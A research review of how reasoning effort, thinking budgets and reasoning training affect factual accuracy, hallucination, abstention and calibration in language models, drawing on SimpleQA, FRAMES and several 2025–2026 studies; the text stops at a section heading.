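Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered wrongly at only one of two thinking levels and checked what it had done at the other. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors at high effort, but it declined 93% of the questions it stopped getting wrong rather than answering them correctly.

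This is good evidence that thinking time mainly changed how readily the models answered. If long thinking had made gpt-oss-20b worse at recalling facts, many of its new errors would have replaced correct answers, but at most 5% did. The Grok result also shows that longer thinking can make some models more likely to answer and others less likely.

Longer thinking seems to have raised gpt-oss-20b's confidence in answers that were no better than before, while its threshold for answering stayed the same. A lower threshold doesn't fully explain the result, because it should also have produced more correct answers, and almost all of the additional answers were wrong.

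### Confirmation bias in the chains of thought

This may happen because wrong answers tended to appear early in the long chains of thought and then recur, supported by invented details.

One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, expressed uncertainty and abstained. At high effort, it considered several other years, kept returning to 2005 and gave that as its answer. Its chain of thought cited an entry on his CV, a list on the society's website and a memory of having read that list, although the model had no access to any documents. The chain of thought also included the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out the correct answer.

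One FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before that title. The correct answer is Handsome Jack. At low effort, the model abstained. At higher effort, it assumed a release date of 2024, chose the wrong game and answered "The Ark". Partway through its reasoning, it had written down the correct dates, 2012 and 2022, but dismissed them, writing that "2022 is not 10 years prior".

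Both examples look like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two possible effects of a model's prior belief, one on the reasoning it writes and the other on how it gets from that reasoning to an answer. To demonstrate either effect, researchers need to know what the model believed before it started reasoning.

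The chains of thought don't show whether an answer that appears early and keeps recurring reflects confirmation bias or is the only candidate the model can generate. A stronger test would plant a right or wrong answer at the start of the chain and compare how the model treats each. Zhao and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. An earlier abstract states that extended reasoning can induce confirmation bias, while the revised paper describes only patterns consistent with it, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

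*DERELAB* (2026), a more direct test, suggests the opposite. It measures whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence conflicts with it, and it found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But with extended thinking, Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias on one of the two reasoning types, and it stuck to its earlier answers less than any other model on both. The two results may be compatible, because *DERELAB* puts the new evidence in the prompt, where a model can check its belief against it. A model answering a closed-book question has to produce its own evidence, and the model in the Mylopoulos example made some up.

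### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

If longer thinking inflates confidence, the effect should also appear in the confidence that models state. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three depths of reasoning, asking for an answer and a confidence level each time. It measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On SimpleQA, deeper reasoning raised accuracy slightly and calibration error much more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where thinking does help, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%.

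They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on these is zero by definition, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high effort, this error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This supports the idea that more thinking inflates confidence, and shows that the effect varies by model. However, stated confidence may not determine whether a model abstains.

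Mei and colleagues then gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws. This made the confidence estimates of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more accurate, especially on SimpleQA. Apparently the reasoning contained visible weaknesses that the models had not given enough weight in the first run. But Claude became more overconfident when it reviewed its reasoning.

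Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a similar drift on a different task. Models had to predict how confident experts had been in statements from UN climate reports, from "low" to "very high". Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence more as its thinking budget grew. Gemini models with web search reached 88% to 89% accuracy, against at most 49% for reasoning models without it. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the reports print the confidence levels next to the statements, and a search may have found them.

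### When longer thinking helped

The Gemini 2.5 models were the clearest exceptions to the flat accuracy. On SimpleQA and FRAMES, their F-scores rose by more than 5 points as the budget grew, mostly because they got more questions right. At the smallest budget, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

The two Gemini models behaved differently when they ran out of thinking tokens. Flash tended to abstain, so a larger budget gave it both more correct answers and more errors. In one case, it abstained with 256 tokens, but with 512 it wrote that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all confirmed a figure of $2 million for a bond that was actually $3,000. Pro more often answered anyway. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Pro's visible reasoning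 stopped after it had worked out the new birth year, 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and it correctly named Harold Wilson. When Pro's budget on FRAMES rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it stopped making became correct answers.

These gains mostly appeared on questions with several steps, and they show what a model loses when it is interrupted. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b's F-score on FRAMES rose by 5.7 points from low to medium effort, then stayed flat at high effort although the model used three times as many tokens. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* also reports that smaller models gained from longer thinking on complex questions. But it combined this with training on reasoning examples and information from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), so its results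 don't show what a model can recall unaided.

Access to documents matters even more. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the error share from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens didn't change accuracy and raised the error share by more than 10 points. The model and questions were the same, so extra thinking evidently helped only when the model could find new information.

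### The instruction to abstain

The wording of the prompt can matter more than thinking time. When told to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction for these two models. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. Because the prompts differed, error shares can't safely be compared between models, though comparisons within one model remain fair.

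They also tested several other models without the instruction. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of all questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 70%. Longer thinking still didn't steadily reduce errors or raise accuracy, so its lack of benefit doesn't depend on the instruction, though the error rate does.

### Many attempts instead of one long one

A developer can also use extra computation to make many separate attempts and take the most common answer. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compared a single attempt with votes among 5, 10 and 15 attempts. Accuracy again barely changed for most models. The largest gain was about 4%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, and it took 15 times the computation.

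Errors fell for every model, by 8% for GPT-5 mini, about 5% for o3-mini and over 15% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, most of the eliminated errors became abstentions (74% for GPT-5 mini, 80% for o3-mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 56% became abstentions and the rest became correct answers.

Voting probably lowers errors because a model's guesses are split among different answers, while its abstentions all count as the same answer. If a model names four different years in nine attempts and abstains in the other six, "I don't know" can win the vote. One long chain of thought has no such check, since each new step builds on the earlier ones. For GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, extra computation raised errors when it was used to extend one chain and lowered them when it was used for voting, so the amount of computation alone can't explain the increase in errors.

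Ghosal and colleagues (2025) also favour voting in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*. They argue that the apparent gains from extended thinking are a by-product of model uncertainty and the way tests measure success, and they report up to 20% higher accuracy from parallel attempts with the same amount of computation. On factual questions, voting seems to mostly improve precision.

### Thinking switched off

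Another appendix compares little or no thinking with a modest amount. The table gives the SimpleQA results, with attempt rate and precision calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Attempted, off → on | Precision, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 56% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 63% | 15% → 35% |
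| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 42% → 71% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 61% → 72% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 81% → 33% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 53% → 37% | 8% → 9% |

Switching thinking on is different from extending it. Precision rose for five of the six models, and Claude's two-point fall could be due to chance. On FRAMES, precision rose for all six.

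The error share can mislead because it can rise even when precision improves. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error share rose by 19 points, but about 34% of its additional answers were right, slightly above its earlier precision of 30%, so its overall precision rose a little.

The effect of more thinking on how often a model attempts an answer can reverse. GPT-5 mini attempted 97% of the questions with minimal thinking and 63% at low effort. At high effort, its error share was at least 15 points higher than at low effort, so with flat accuracy its attempt rate must have risen to nearly 80%.

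### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly on the models of 2026, but several results bear on parts of them. Accuracy differs little between the highest effort settings. In the AA-Omniscience results that Jackson and colleagues maintain, GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right at its "xhigh" setting and 56% at "high". On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at maximum effort and 67% one step below. Jackson and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh on the index that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. These results compare only settings at which the models already think a great deal.

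*HalluHard* (2026) tested long answers by asking models about legal cases and sampling up to five claims from each of 300 responses. A claim counted as hallucinated if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Model and effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims sampled | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | about 680 |
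| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | about 980 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | about 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | about 640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | about 770 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | about 800 |

Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims at high effort than at low effort, both supported and unsupported, as OpenAI described for o3. But its precision didn't fall, because roughly 60% of the additional claims were supported, slightly more than the share at low effort. GPT-5.2 improved sharply when thinking was turned on, but its results rose and fell as thinking increased further. Because claims were capped at five per response, the true increase in detail is probably larger than measured. On a separate set of short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking than without, especially about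 obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

Two tests outside factual recall found that reasoning effort had little effect. In the synthetic world of *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved only from 7.2% to 8.1%. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix software bugs that didn't exist. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

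The most direct challenge to the 2025 results concerns gpt-oss-20b, the model whose errors rose most. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models with questions about plausible but made-up terms and names, so any substantive answer was a hallucination. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less often at medium effort than at low effort. Its hallucination rate fell from 73% to 44% for questions about where a made-up term came from, and from 56% to 38% for questions about the date of a made-up event or other named entity.

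Part of the gap may come from counting only completed answers. At medium effort, the model often hit the token limit before finishing. If it was struggling to settle on an answer in those cases, leaving them out could make medium effort look better than it was. The questions differ too. A long search of memory for something that doesn't exist may turn up nothing, whereas Mylopoulos is a real person whose career gave the model plenty of material for a wrong answer.

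## Experiments on whether reasoning recovers more facts

Longer thinking rarely improved accuracy, but with thinking on, GPT-5 could produce many facts on SimpleQA that its quick answers missed. Several 2026 studies measured how common such facts are and how reasoning helps retrieve them. If reasoning retrieves facts that a model would otherwise get wrong, it can raise both recall and precision.

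### Facts that models store but fail to produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't access. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in pretraining data. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

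To test whether a model stores this fact, they gave it the article's text up to the bassist's name. The model then either continued the text or answered a question about the missing name, in both cases without thinking. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two about the bassist's name and two about the band's. Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as stored if most answers to either storage prompt were right, and as recalled only if most answers to each of the four questions were right.

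The table shows results for six of their 13 models, as percentages of all facts. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled | Share of unrecalled facts that thinking recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
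| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |

GPT-5 stored 95% of the facts but directly recalled only 62%, and thinking recovered almost two-thirds of the difference. When a model had not stored a fact, thinking recovered it less than 20% of the time. This is good evidence that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts, since the success of lucky guesses would not depend so heavily on whether the model had stored the fact. Deduction from other facts might depend on this somewhat, but these questions need only one step.

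Thinking also helped most where quick recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for popular ones.

Most of these gains must have come from correct answers replacing wrong ones, rather than from a greater willingness to answer. Calderon and colleagues excluded abstentions and partly correct answers from their grades, but these were under 5% of responses, so the models were already answering nearly every question. The gains therefore raised precision as well as recall.

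The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of thinking, because they don't subtract the facts that a model recalled without thinking but lost with it. The storage test can also overstate how many facts a model stores, since an article's opening may help the model infer the missing name. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so a model that stores 95% of them may store a much smaller share of the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

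*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found further signs of stored facts by giving models only the first token of the right answer. The study tested 16 open models and excluded single-token answers, since the hint would reveal them in full. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The hint gives away the beginning of the answer, so some of the corrections may just be easier guesses. But the models also solved most of the same questions without the hint in at least some of their attempts at reasoning. Without the hint or reasoning, they rarely found the right beginning because they favored a wrong one.

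### Reasoning switched on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three hybrid models that can answer with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's stored knowledge. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

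To find out which answers a model can reach at all, they measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is right. They collected *n* = 100 answers to each question in each mode. If *r* of those answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. If 5 of the 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A model's score is the average over all questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

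Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets, and its lead over quick mode often widened as *k* grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@*k*. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have shrunk, because enough quick attempts would eventually find the same answers. Reasoning therefore led to right answers that the models almost never produced in quick mode, even in 100 attempts.

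Breaking a complicated question into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones. But few questions were complex, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Extra computation from meaningless text

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

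Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The gain might come only from being in reasoning mode, perhaps because the model had more training in that mode. To check, the experimenters also tried the filler sentence once, still in reasoning mode. This helped less than the long filler, so the amount of text mattered.

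For example, one question was what year the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, Flash answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. Flash also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but not when given a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and declined from about 4,000. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the whole range of *k*.

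For a single attempt, though, filler provided between about 60% and 85% of the accuracy gain from normal reasoning. This is a range because Flash's accuracy with normal reasoning, 27.9%, is known for only 975 of the 1,000 questions.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of open models, reports that 50 filler tokens that count upward ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that involves adding two facts. The filler worked only when it came after the question, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to process it. But *Think Fast* (2026), which tested frontier models on a range of tasks without reasoning, found practically no effect from filler of any length. The benefit may be specific to certain models or to tasks that depend on recall.

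### Related facts as prompts for memory

The content of the reasoning also matters. Flash's chains of thought rarely contained a derivation but often listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

They tested this in three steps:

1. A language model extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that only repeated the question.
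2. A language model removed statements that gave away either the correct answer or the answer Flash had chosen.
3. Flash received the remaining facts as background and answered again with reasoning off.

To control for the extra computation, the experimenters also gave Flash meaningless text of about the same length in place of the facts. Flash did considerably better with the facts, which recovered most of the pass@*k* gain from reasoning even with reasoning off. When the experimenters inserted the list of facts as if it were Flash's own reasoning, Flash matched its full-reasoning result on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens.

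One question was who the tenth king of Nepal was. Flash answered Jitari Malla without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With reasoning off, it still answered Birendra when given that list without the statement that gave away the answer. When given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

The filter in this test left in facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question, and these could still hint at the answer. When the test was repeated without any facts that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerably larger than that of meaningless text. So the related facts do seem to help, though some of the original effect probably came from the model seeing the answer's name.

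### False facts in the reasoning

A model that recalls facts to help it answer a question may recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the 100 chains of thought generated for each question. They called a chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out chains with no facts or with facts that the checker could not judge.

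On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean chains led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the "false" facts may have been true but obscure.

These gaps don't measure how much harm a false fact does, because a question about an obscure person is likely to produce both false facts and a wrong answer, even if neither causes the other. To control for this, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten chains of each type, and dropped those that the model always or never got right.

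They then plotted each question by the success rate of its clean chains (horizontal axis) and its hallucinated chains (vertical axis). If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA Verified line passes through zero, a question answered correctly in 50% of clean chains would be answered correctly in 42% of hallucinated ones.

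By this measure, the difference is much smaller than the overall gaps suggest, so question difficulty probably explains most of those gaps. Even this smaller difference may be an overestimate, because a success rate based on as few as ten chains is imprecise, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. A bad start may also make a chain more likely to produce both false facts and a wrong answer. Planting a false fact in an otherwise identical chain would better test whether false facts cause wrong answers.

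The link could still be useful for choosing among several chains. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with the answers they already had:

| Chains kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The simulation left out questions with no suitable chains, leaving 975 and 961 questions in the two sets. On SimpleQA Verified, about two-thirds of the 3.4-point gain came from preferring chains that state facts, which requires no fact-checking. The rest relied on checking those facts with web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. The simulation is therefore more useful as a guide to what training might reward than as a way to run a closed-book model, since an outcome reward ignores whether the facts in a chain are true.

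### Training models to recall facts

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether models already reason about facts as well as they can. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b got 45.2% right with reasoning suppressed and 60.1% with it on. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. The phrase raised trivia scores for all four reasoning models they tested, though negligibly for the smallest. It slightly lowered the mathematics scores of the three open models. They infer that reasoning training had prepared these models better for mathematics than for recalling facts.

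gpt-oss-20b was then trained on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. An answer scored 1 point if it exactly matched the reference, half a point if it contained the reference, and zero otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. A wrong answer therefore scored no lower than an abstention.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment in which the models answered without a chain of thought. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so that a model could not score by memorising the answers. The table compares accuracy before and after training in the two studies.

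| Test | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% → 70.0% | 63.5% → 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% → 34.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% → 4.1% | 5.4% → 4.7% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each test. But both studies found clear gains on ordinary trivia and negligible gains on SimpleQA. These fairly small models rarely answer a SimpleQA question correctly, so the training has few correct answers to reward.

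The gains without reasoning suggest that reinforcement learning can improve recall without improving the reasoning. Ma and Hewitt's results also suggest this. Training lengthened their model's chains of thought on TriviaQA only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the reasoning did not look consistently better. For example, when the model was asked before training who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, it considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on a Pakistani writer named Abdul Hamid. After training, its entire chain of thought was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

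Yang and colleagues also examined where the new right answers came from. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question, then looked at the questions where the model's most probable answer was wrong. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, training fixed the error about half the time. If it had never appeared, training fixed only 6% to 13% of the errors. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. Training had mostly made the models favor right answers that they could already produce with enough attempts.

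This is a real gain for a user who asks a question only once, and it shows how reasoning training that includes factual questions could improve recall. But neither study reports how often its models abstained, so some of the improvement could come from answering more questions.

### Why longer thinking adds so little

These gains are compatible with the flat returns from longer thinking because most of them come from comparing reasoning with no reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues turned on thinking, the models used only about 190 to 620 reasoning tokens per SimpleQA question on average. That seems to be enough to recall related facts and provide much of the benefit of extra computation. After that, a model has probably retrieved most of what it can, and further reasoning gives it more chances to arrive at a wrong answer. The decline with very long filler also suggests an optimal length.

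Turning thinking on can improve both precision and recall. On the multi-step questions of FRAMES, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 14.6% of questions correctly and 10.4% incorrectly with minimal thinking, compared with 64.9% correctly and 15.4% incorrectly at low effort. Its attempt rate more than tripled, from 25% to 80%, yet its precision rose from 58% to 81%. Correct answers accounted for about 91% of the increase in attempts.

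o1's score already includes the benefit of turning reasoning on, so that benefit can't explain why o3 answered more questions correctly. More training on factual questions could explain it, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3 had more of this training than o1.

Pass@*k* also differs from the accuracy and error share of a single answer because it counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, however many others are wrong. Suppose two models each get a question right in 10 of 100 attempts. In the other 90, one abstains and the other gives wrong answers. They have the same pass@*k* for every *k*, but the first has a precision of 100% and the second has a precision of 10%.

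Pass@*k* can rise a lot even if a model also hallucinates more. Gekhman and colleagues don't report abstentions separately from wrong answers, so their results show that reasoning makes more right answers reachable, but not that it makes a model more precise. Reasoning might also raise pass@*k* just by making a model's answers more varied, which makes it more likely that one of them is right by luck.

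Calderon and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only by making a model's answers more varied. They counted how often models answered each question correctly in eight attempts. More variety should increase the number of questions a model gets right once or twice, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. With thinking on, six models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got more questions right nearly every time, so variety alone can't explain their gains.

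The result was different for Gemma 3 models, which had no dedicated reasoning training and reasoned only when prompted. Reasoning made them more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently. GPT-4.1, which was also prompted to reason, became slightly more consistent. Reasoning training may therefore help make thinking a reliable aid to recall. But the Gemma models are also smaller and learned from different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

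## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Researchers can study the effect of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from. Switching a model's thinking on or off shows only the effect of the chain of thought, because the model has had reasoning training either way. Developers of open models often release both the original and the reasoning model, and several groups have compared such pairs since 2025. Their results conflict, largely because few of the studies count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

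### Accuracy by training recipe

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 pairs of models on SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, all closed-book. They grouped the pairs by training method: fine-tuning on example chains of thought followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or only fine-tuning on chains of thought, usually written by a stronger model (distillation).

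| Recipe | Baseline → reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
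| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
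| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raised accuracy in every comparison, but on SimpleQA only DeepSeek-R1 gained much. The others gained a point or less, about what chance could produce. The Qwen3-32B row compares two modes of one trained model, so it belongs with the experiments on thinking time. Reinforcement learning alone lowered five of six scores, and fine-tuning alone lowered seven of ten.

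Yao and colleagues conclude that the combined recipe reduces hallucination and that the shorter recipes increase it, but they report only the share of correct answers. The grading instructions included a "not attempted" label, but the results don't include how often it was used, so it is unclear whether a model began to abstain more or less. The gains could come from better recall or a lower answering threshold, and the losses from lost knowledge, a higher threshold, or responses that never reached an answer.

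For some pairs, we can guess a little further. Yao and colleagues gave the pretrained baselines three example questions to show them the format, and a pretrained model that continues this pattern will probably answer almost every question. If so, GLM-4-32B-Base got about 32% of TriviaQA wrong. GLM-4-Z1-32B got 71% right, so it got at most 29% wrong. The reasoning model would then have gained recall without losing precision.

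### Why the shorter recipes lost accuracy

Some of the losses came from responses that broke down. Yao and colleagues had a language model check wrong responses for two faults: reasoning that keeps repeating one flawed thought, and a final answer that doesn't match the reasoning. Asked for a line from *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same speech until it ran out of room and never answered. A distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, then named Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the right answer, although the bandleader was Jelly Roll Morton.)

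On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses contained repetition and 4.3% contained a mismatch. Together, these responses account for at most about 12% of all questions, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 points. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, much of the loss has some other cause.

It seems more likely that DeepMath-Zero became worse at producing facts than that it forgot so many of them. Of the four pairs that Yao and colleagues measured, its parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) had changed the least. GLM-4-Z1-32B's had changed almost 300 times as much on average, and its accuracy rose. The average is a crude measure, though, since a small change to the right parameters can matter a lot.

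Distillation may also do harm by training a small model on DeepSeek-R1's confident statements of facts that the small model doesn't know. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts seemed to increase hallucination, perhaps because the model learns to state things confidently without knowing them. That would lower the model's threshold for answering without adding to its knowledge.

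The prompts may also have exaggerated the losses. To keep the comparison fair, Yao and colleagues put the same example questions into the prompts of chat models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. Models distilled from R1 could well have the same weakness.

### Changes in calibration

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration error on TriviaQA for four of the pairs. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of attempts that matched it as the model's confidence.

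| Reasoning model | Recipe | Calibration error, baseline → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 0.146 → 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.110 → 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.112 → 0.127 |

Calibration bears on precision more directly than accuracy does, because a poorly calibrated model gains less from answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA accuracy rose by 1.7 points while its calibration became much worse, so a model can get more questions right even as its confidence becomes a worse guide to which ones it should answer.

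Four pairs of models are too few to establish a rule about training recipes. GLM-4-Z1-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ended up with almost the same calibration error. The error fell for GLM and rose for R1-Distill mainly because GLM's baseline was worse.

### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

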